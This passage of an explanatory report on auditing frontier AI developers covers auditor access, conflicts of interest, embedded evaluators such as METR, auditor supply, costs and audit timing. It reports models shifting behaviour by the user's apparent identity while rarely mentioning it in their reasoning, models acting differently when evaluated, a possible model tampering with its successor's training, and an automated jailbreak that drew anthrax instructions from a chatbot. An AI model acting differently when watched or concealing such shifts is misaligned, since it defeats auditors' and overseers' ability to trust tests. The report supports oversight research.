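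This may change soon. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal systems comparable to an employee's (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* also mentions plans for pilot audits by AVERI, a think tank he started to promote frontier auditing, although it does not aim to become a regular auditor. For an audit to reach AAL-2, however, the auditors also have to spend months using their access.

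### When the model recognises who is asking

Auditors who test a model usually hope that it will behave the same way with them as with other users. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being evaluated. In August 2026 Transluce published evidence that the user's apparent identity also affects how a model behaves.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested Claude models through Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's email address. They made up accounts for 280 people: 70 well-known figures in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 invented members of the American public. They used each account to ask the model the same questions, about 100 for each of several tasks. The model had to predict what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade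 answers, and respond to possibly harmful requests.

The average differences were small. Compared with ordinary users, well-known AI figures made the model 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Strangers with the same employers had a similar but weaker effect.

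Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its predictions fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user was the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. Zhong and colleagues stress that these effects are not evidence about the people themselves and are almost certainly an accident of training. They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies, and 22 were less confident in their predictions when the user was Askell.

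Reading the model's reasoning does little to help detect this. In the main experiment, the model mentioned recognising the user in under 1 per cent of cases. Some older models mentioned it more often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30 per cent of cases with Askell, while the later Opus 4.7 did so in under 2 per cent, although its behaviour still changed.

For most audits, a shift of one or two points would not matter. If a developer promises that its model will flag 90 per cent of dangerous requests and an auditor measures 97 per cent, the model would pass with or without the shift. A result of 91 per cent would be less convincing, because the true figure could be below 90. Outright refusals hardly changed on average, which is reassuring because auditors often measure them. Zhong and colleagues also tested mostly what models say about themselves and how they answer set questions, not how well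 they perform critical tasks. Several of their pilot tests with more objective questions found no effect.

Auditors can no longer assume that the user's name is irrelevant. They could run the same test from several accounts, including an ordinary customer's and one that appears to belong to an engineer at the company, and publish the worst result. The company would have to allow this. If it gives the auditor only one account, under the audit firm's name, every conversation may contain a clue that the model is being tested.

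Auditors could also look at real conversations. In Krywko's article, Chiodo argues that auditors must "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a random sample does not let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are right, because past conversations can show whether a model treats ordinary users as it treated the auditor, but they cannot show how it would respond to a request nobody has yet made, such as one for help sabotaging a power station.

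### Why companies limit access, and how to make it safer

Real conversations contain users' private information, and privacy law restricts who may read them. Companies have other good reasons to limit access. An auditor who learns how a company trains its models could reveal this, even unintentionally, when later auditing a competitor. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material. And anyone who steals a model's weights has a copy of the product, so each extra person or laptop with access increases the risk of theft.

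Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they saw nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses.

One solution is a secure test environment, where the company supplies the model, the auditor supplies the tests, and only the agreed results leave. The auditor cannot copy the model, and the company cannot see the tests and train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, running on chips with sealed areas that protect both sides' data. Brundage and colleagues note that these trials used only small systems that were not in commercial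 use. Such an environment works best for tests that the auditor can write in advance, because an auditor who wants to follow up on something odd needs more freedom.

On-site review gives the auditor that freedom. The auditor works in the company's offices or on computers the company monitors, and can open files and question staff without taking confidential information away. But the company may be able to see which files the auditor opens and guess what the auditor suspects. On-site access can also be too brief. Six days at OpenAI may be enough to investigate one incident, but an AAL-2 audit takes months.

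Auditors can also limit what each of their own staff knows. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. During mergers, companies similarly let a separate "clean team" examine a rival's secrets and keep that team away from decisions in which it could misuse them. These methods reduce leaks but make abstraction errors more likely. If one team examines the model and another examines the servers, nobody may notice that a safe model has access to an unsafe server. At least one person on the audit therefore needs to see everything.

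Companies can still use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediators to settle access disputes quickly. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. For example, if a developer will not let anyone examine the models its own engineers use, the auditor should not conclude that those models are safe. Financial auditors similarly qualify their opinion or decline to give one when they cannot get enough evidence.

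Redactions raise the same problem after the audit. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic would keep the right to redact sensitive or proprietary information from outside evaluators' findings, but would not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

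METR's reviews suggest a partial solution. Anthropic showed the reviewers both the redacted and unredacted versions of its sabotage reports and let them comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. In 2025 METR judged the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, which Anthropic did. Illinois could require its auditors to comment on redactions in the same way.

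## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most AI audits, the organization being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee, controls access and decides whether to hire the same auditor again. Even an auditor with full access can therefore write a lenient report.

### How a lenient auditor keeps the work

Suppose a developer needs an audit every year and invites three firms to bid. Its staff can ask other companies how strict each firm was and choose the firm that found the fewest problems. The developer then negotiates the fee and the scope, so it can buy four weeks of work on a job that needs eight. During the audit, it controls how fast the auditor gets answers and which engineers are available for interviews. If it dislikes the report, it can hire another firm next year.

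An audit firm that wants to keep a developer's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose the firm makes a profit of $500,000 a year from the contract and hopes to keep it for six more years. If a harsh report would cut the chance of keeping it from 90 to 50 per cent, writing that report costs the firm an expected $1.2 million (0.4 × 6 × $500,000), more than twice the profit on this year's audit. Other developers may also hear about the report and avoid the firm. An honest firm can accept these losses, but its lenient competitors will have more clients and end up doing most of the audits.

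An audit firm that passes every client should eventually lose its reputation, and its reports should then lose their value. This is more likely in financial auditing, where a client's bankruptcy can expose a bad audit, than in AI auditing, where a bad audit can stay hidden for longer. If an auditor wrongly concludes that a hiring tool treats women fairly, the women the tool rejects will rarely find out why.

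### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from environmental auditing, where others could check the auditors' measurements. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some plants and measured the effects over two years.

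The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. In the new system, each plant was assigned an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

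Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit should have cost. Some of their auditors probably did not take all the readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in their boiler smoke, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings, so it seems that auditors were inventing numbers that were within the limit but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

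The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

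Some cheating continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39 per cent of their particle readings as just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14 per cent in that range.

The experiment also cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant under that system got all the parts. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still skip measurements.

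The old rules included some remedies that people now suggest for AI. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year. The regulator had to recertify the teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports. Firms still filed them. Forcing plants to change auditors does little if a reputation for leniency helps a firm win work from other plants.

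### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that chooses its own auditor has nearly the same incentive to pick a lenient one as a textile mill in Gujarat does. Assigning auditors and paying them centrally could work for AI audits too, and hiring tools would be the easiest place to start. A city could charge each vendor a flat fee, assign it an auditor from a list, and pay a second firm to recalculate a fifth of the results from the same applicant records.

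Back-checks are harder for frontier models. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same point with the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor. A developer may have changed its model in that time. Two honest, skilled teams may also reach different results because they try different ways of getting round a model's safeguards. A regulator could store the exact version that the auditor tested and have someone repeat 500 of the tests on it. This would catch an auditor who invented scores, but not one who judged the safeguards too generously.

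Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the experiment, and each team had to have the same set of technical qualifications. Organisations that examine frontier developers have much more varied skills, so a random draw could send a cybersecurity firm to judge whether a model can help make a biological virus. The assigning body would have to match auditors to the work, which would require knowing a good deal about both.

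Accurate reports may also have less effect on AI developers. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten, so plants had good reason to fear an honest audit. The fines that frontier developers face in Illinois are mild by comparison.

### Training and repeat visits

Companies that buy from foreign factories often arrange audits of working conditions there. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, which fits the result from Gujarat. They also reported fewer when the audit team had less training or experience, and when one of its members had audited the same factory before.

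This evidence is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned the auditors at random. A factory may have fewer violations on the second visit because it fixed the ones the auditor found on the first. Familiarity may also make auditors less critical. But a frontier developer is so complicated that an auditor who has audited it before has a large advantage. Changing part of the team each year would keep some of that experience and bring in people who have no earlier conclusions to defend.

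### What the American laws forbid

California's SB 813 lets independent verification organisations charge market-rate fees. Both SB 813 and Illinois's SB 315 forbid fees that depend on the result. SB 315 also bans financial ties, though presumably not the audit fee itself. California's AB 1405 sets independence standards for auditors in the state's registry.

Bans on result-based fees prevent a developer from promising a bonus for a clean report. But the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer, which chooses who gets next year's contract. The firm in the earlier example would lose an expected $1.2 million by writing a harsh report, even though its fee was legal and fixed in advance.

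Legislators have left this problem unsolved before. When the United States reformed financial auditing with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the rule. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

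### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want companies to hire auditors on standard terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable one, and they call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

AI developers could fund audits through a common pool. Each developer would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the pool would pay auditors enough to cover the work. Developers could then no longer save money by choosing a firm that skips tests. But if they still chose their own auditors, they could pick lenient ones, so someone else would need to assign the auditors.

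Anthropic proposed something similar in its June 2026 framework for federal legislation. Developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping", The Decoder reported. The ratings would be hard to produce, because someone would have to know which problems each evaluator had missed. Anthropic (2026) also argues that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law. This would make a lenient report less valuable, since the developer could not rely on it to stop a lawsuit.

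The users of audits could also pay for them. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Insurers or large customers such as banks might pay for AI audits, but each would prefer to let another pay, particularly if the report is public.

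A cap on the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one client would make it easier for the auditor to risk losing a client. Rules for financial auditors commonly set the limit at 10 to 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An audit firm needs at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15 per cent, but only six companies signed the White House accord, so a specialist that audited only those six would break the limit. A big accounting firm would meet it easily, so a cap might push the work towards firms that know less about AI. A specialist could comply by also auditing hospitals or banks that use AI, but this would take its experts away from frontier models.

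An auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason not to annoy it, and a former employee may end up auditing decisions they helped make. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a cooling-off period for moves between developer and auditor, in both directions. The drawback is that some of the few people with the right skills would have to wait before using them.

### Evaluators inside the company

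In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to bring in a team of outside evaluators and give them ongoing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers.

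The main argument for embedding evaluators is that dangerous behaviour can begin long before a model is finished. Testers who saw only the final version could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model could also do harm inside the company before its release, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator.

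Under Anthropic's first arrangement, announced on 15 October, six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others including Hugging Face, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI had not announced a plan to bring in evaluators by 19 October, although its head, Sam Altman, had welcomed Amodei's proposal, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

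METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the redacted information, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

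### The first results and the redactions

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

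Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR's staff had started work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's proposal, so older terms may have applied. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

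METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on one important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left this out, but one disagreement is limited evidence of independence, especially alongside a reassuring conclusion about the overall risk.

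### Whether embedded evaluators can be independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

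METR's funding is a less direct problem. IT之家 reported that Anthropic does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their staff and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies. But METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges considers a form of payment. METR also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects, but cannot prove, that the money was meant for METR from the start.

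The free use of models seems the weakest of these objections, since METR mostly used them to analyse data for the assessment. The social ties are harder to dismiss. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, and evaluators who share an office with the client's staff are likely to become more involved. Auditors in Gujarat became much more honest when their incentives changed, which is encouraging, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant.

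METR's size limits what it can examine. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

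The comparison with banks is also misleading, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot remove them. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed legislation that would include both audits and embedded evaluators. Such a law could stop a developer from removing evaluators altogether, but the developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one unless someone else chose the evaluator.

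In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow. IT之家 reported that in October the company was preparing to go public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, and that much of its investor presentation was about safety. A reassuring report from METR could therefore be worth a great deal to Anthropic, even though METR earns nothing from it.

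The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that even a completely independent evaluator would not be enough. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and she thinks researchers cannot develop good standards unless they can see the evidence and argue about it, rather than rely on evaluators' private judgement. Anthropic replies that some of its information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are legitimate, but commercial secrets about training often lose their value quickly, so Anthropic could agree to release much of the redacted evidence after a year. It could also act on its June proposal without waiting for a law, by letting an outside body choose its next evaluators.

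## How many qualified auditors there are and how many are needed

An outside body can assign auditors to AI developers only if there are enough qualified auditors, and there is no official count of them. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing. For now, anyone who wants a figure has to estimate it from staff lists, budgets and accreditation notices, which measure quite different things.

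### Evaluators and government institutes

One of the largest groups of specialists works at UK AISI, a British government institute. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, while *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports roughly 100 employees in all. The government has backed the institute with £360 million. The institute does not audit companies, and the companies do not tell it how they trained their top models.

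The American counterpart, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The American think tank IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee there at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28, with nothing left for computers or managers. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan.

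In November 2026 METR listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team. It has money to grow, as METR says donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August. But much of its work is research into how to measure risk. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's earlier statement that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, which it had tested in informal pilots. METR has since moved closer to auditing by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, but most of its researchers are still not full-time auditors.

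AVERI, a think tank that promotes frontier auditing, planned to have 14 staff. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Its staff contribute more to ideas about auditing than to the number of auditors.

### Certifiers, assurance firms and notified bodies

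Firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 are easier to find, but they check how a company manages AI and do not have to test its models. A national accreditation body, which is UKAS in Britain and usually ANAB in the United States, first checks that the certifier is competent. ANAB's requirements in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* include ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for these certifiers.

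In November 2025, BSI became the first certifier to get UKAS accreditation for the standard, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). By March 2026 it also held Dutch and American accreditation, so adding up the three countries' lists would count it three times. DQS (2026), ControlCase and LRQA have announced accreditations too. The number of certifiers is also a poor measure of capacity, since one might have three people who understand AI and another sixty.

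Individuals can now get accredited certificates as well. In August 2026, PECB became the first body that UKAS accredited to certify people who audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). TRECCERT was the first that ANAB accredited to do so. These certificates, too, cover auditing management systems, not testing models.

In 2024 the British government estimated that 524 firms in the country sold AI assurance goods or services, and that 84 of them specialised in AI assurance. The total is a poor measure of how many auditors there are, because it includes firms that only sell software, such as a program for detecting bias, and do no auditing.

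The smallest figure is for notified bodies, the outside assessors of some high-risk AI in Europe. Probably none had been designated to assess AI by the end of 2026, and the delays began with the national authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before their August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities under the AI Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies.

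### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate prices for their AI Assurance Levels, which run from a few weeks of mostly outside testing (AAL-1) to continuous inspection (AAL-4). An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues call these estimates loose and very uncertain.

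If an auditor costs $350,000 a year, as at the American centre, and spends 40 weeks a year on audits, each week of auditing costs $8,750. At that rate, the price of an AAL-1 audit pays for 34 to 69 person-weeks, and $1 million pays for about 114. AVERI's planned budget comes to about $460,000 per employee per year, which would reduce the AAL-1 range to 26 to 52 person-weeks. Any money spent on computing or travel lowers these figures.

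One METR employee recently spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also spent about 27 person-weeks on a single question: how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### How many auditors frontier developers need

The number of auditors needed depends on how many things they audit, how often, and how long each audit takes:

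auditors needed = units × audits per unit per year × person-weeks per audit ÷ working weeks per year

Suppose 15 frontier developers each release six models a year, and each release takes 24 person-weeks to audit. That makes 90 audits and 2,160 person-weeks of work a year. If each auditor has 40 weeks a year for audits after holidays, training and writing proposals, the work needs 54 full-time auditors.

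Auditing each company as a whole every year would take more auditors. If one such audit takes 208 person-weeks, the equivalent of four people working for 52 weeks, auditing 15 developers would take 3,120 person-weeks, or 78 auditors. Doing both kinds of audit would take 132 auditors.

These numbers are assumptions, and the first may be too high, since only six companies signed the White House accord. For six developers, the release audits would need about 22 people and the company-wide audits about 31. But an AAL-1 audit should take more than 24 person-weeks at either of the salary rates above.

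With a fixed number of auditors, more frequent audits have to be shallower. The 54 auditors in the example could spend their year in any of these ways:

| Type of audit | Person-weeks each | Audits per year | What 15 developers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short release audit | 24 | 90 | All six releases each |
| Longer release audit | 48 | 45 | Three of six releases each |
| Company-wide audit | 208 | 10 | One audit each for ten developers, none for the other five |

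A law that requires an audit of every release but sets no minimum depth therefore pushes auditors towards the first row. They would test every new model but might never find out that a company was running a more dangerous one internally. If they did only company-wide audits, a badly protected model could be on sale for months before anyone looked at it. It seems best to combine a thorough audit of the company each year with short checks of releases that differ much from earlier ones.

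The estimate of 54 auditors also holds only if work is spread evenly through the year. If auditors have four weeks to examine a release, 24 person-weeks of work requires six people. If all 15 developers released a model in the same month, they would need 90 auditors that month.

These are still small numbers. AISI alone has more technical staff than the company-wide audits would need. Employing 132 auditors at $350,000 each would cost about $46 million a year, less than donors promised METR in six months. Hiring them would be difficult because most people with the right skills have other jobs, many at the companies that need auditing.

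Auditing other uses of AI could take far more people. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses of AI by American federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo wants courts to defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards, which would give agencies a reason to buy audits. If each audit took four person-weeks, auditing the high-impact uses once a year would take about 45 auditors, and auditing all the uses would take 361. Many of these audits would be easier than testing a frontier model, so a wider range of people could do them.

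### Why qualified people are scarce

A headcount doesn't show shortages of particular skills. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team, because auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. If each of the 90 release audits in the example included three weeks of work by someone who knows how to make dangerous viruses, the audits would need about seven such people. With only four, nearly half the audits would have to omit that part or wait, even if dozens of good programmers were free.

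Pay makes this worse. AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, which is a high salary for a British civil servant, but The Star reports that many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay. If audit firms had to pay each of the 132 auditors in the example $2 million a year, the total would rise from $46 million to $264 million. That is probably more than donors could fund, though a levy on developers could cover it.

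Many experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026. A stake worth $100,000 in early 2023 could have grown to more than $20 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. Few people will give up gains like that for an auditor's salary. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

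Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members do so if they disclose it. This concession is reasonable if the shareholder answers a narrow technical question that someone else can check, but much riskier if no one else on the team understands the answer.

Auditors may also fear lawsuits. If an honest but critical report knocked 1 per cent off the value of a $2 trillion company, shareholders would lose $20 billion, or 40,000 times the fee for a $500,000 audit. The company might sue, and even a hopeless case could ruin a small audit firm. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful.

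Auditors need computing power to run and repeat their tests. METR, for example, relies on free use of the companies' models. A developer that disliked its findings could cut off that access. Contracts could prevent this by setting the amount of computing power before the audit starts, with a reserve for tests the auditor thinks of later.

### Accreditation, mixed teams and academics

Accreditation could help clients tell skilled auditors from unskilled ones. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with a basic qualification in AI, audit methods and ethics, and additional qualifications in specialties such as biosecurity. A separate non-profit would oversee the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The non-profit would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw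 their credentials.

Accreditation alone does not produce more experts, and a strict programme could exclude good people who have no time for exams. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let people without accreditation do limited technical work on an audit. This seems sensible, because a chemist who spends two weeks judging a model's answers about nerve agents does not need to know how to write an audit opinion.

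Mixed teams would make better use of existing experts. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, told Kahn that he imagines "dream teams" drawn from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm and an AI safety non-profit, perhaps with an academic. The accounting firm could manage the evidence and interviews while the specialists test the models. One lead auditor should be responsible for the whole conclusion and understand the specialists' work well enough to question it. Otherwise, a famous accounting firm could sign a report that a small subcontractor had essentially written.

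Universities are the largest source of new auditors. Professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students often already have the technical skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest giving them extra training and paying them for audit work. If each spent eight weeks a year on audits, 270 of them could supply the 2,160 person-weeks needed for release audits in the example. But cooling-off rules would discourage doctoral students who hope to join a frontier developer soon after doing audit work.

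### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want one for auditors and researchers who test AI in good faith, disclose dangerous findings responsibly and do not misuse confidential information. It would also stop companies from suspending these testers' accounts, which can happen because a researcher trying to get a bomb recipe from an AI looks much like a terrorist doing the same. Developers could promise most of this in their terms of service without waiting for a law.

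The protection should not cover careless work. The threat of a lawsuit from victims is one of the few things that might stop an auditor from skipping half the tests and clearing a model that then helps someone attack a hospital. A safe harbour could stop developers from suing over honest unfavourable reports while still letting victims sue over negligent favourable ones. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

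### AI tools that do part of the audit

AI can reduce the number of people an audit needs because it is well suited to some of the work. In May 2026 The Star described four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, more than a human team could type in a working day, and it eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. Someone who knows microbiology still has to judge whether the instructions would work.

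Open-ended investigation is harder to automate. In a test that Anthropic published in July 2025, an AI agent succeeded in only 13 per cent of its attempts to find a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Models have improved considerably since then, so today's agents would probably do better. The result also suggests that a cheap way to use agents is to run many investigations at once and have a person follow up the most promising leads.

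Other tools make it easier to arrange an audit. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot used chips that can certify which program they are running. Each side kept its secrets from the other, though AVERI still had to trust Google at some points. If later auditors can reuse the method, they may spend less time negotiating over confidentiality and more time testing.

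If such tools cut a release audit from 24 person-weeks to 16, the 90 audits in the example would need 36 auditors instead of 54. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower costs but think auditors may then need to spend more on computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel the saving. Auditors also have to check the tools. An AI tool that summarised the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack without detecting the fake ones would have given METR's investigators a false account of the attack. An auditor could test for this by adding a few invented transcripts to the records and checking whether the tool flags them.

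## How audit frequency is set and measured

Auditors can audit on a fixed schedule, respond to events such as a new release, or monitor a company continuously. Timing matters because AI systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Calendar, event-based and continuous audits

A calendar audit takes place at fixed intervals, for example every March. The auditor and the company can plan for it, and comparing one year's audit with the next shows whether the company fixed earlier problems. But the company can tidy its records before the audit, and it may release its riskiest model soon afterwards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses unannounced visits, like those that nuclear and food inspectors make, as a way to see how a company normally works. Such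 visits would be harder to arrange at an AI developer, which may need time to vet the visitors and prepare secure computers.

An event-based audit follows a trigger. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a large jump in a model's abilities, access to new tools, a change in how the company monitors its AI agents, or a serious incident. Auditors can then focus on where the risk has changed. But often only the company can see the trigger, so auditors depend on it to report one. An audit after an incident may also come too late to prevent harm.

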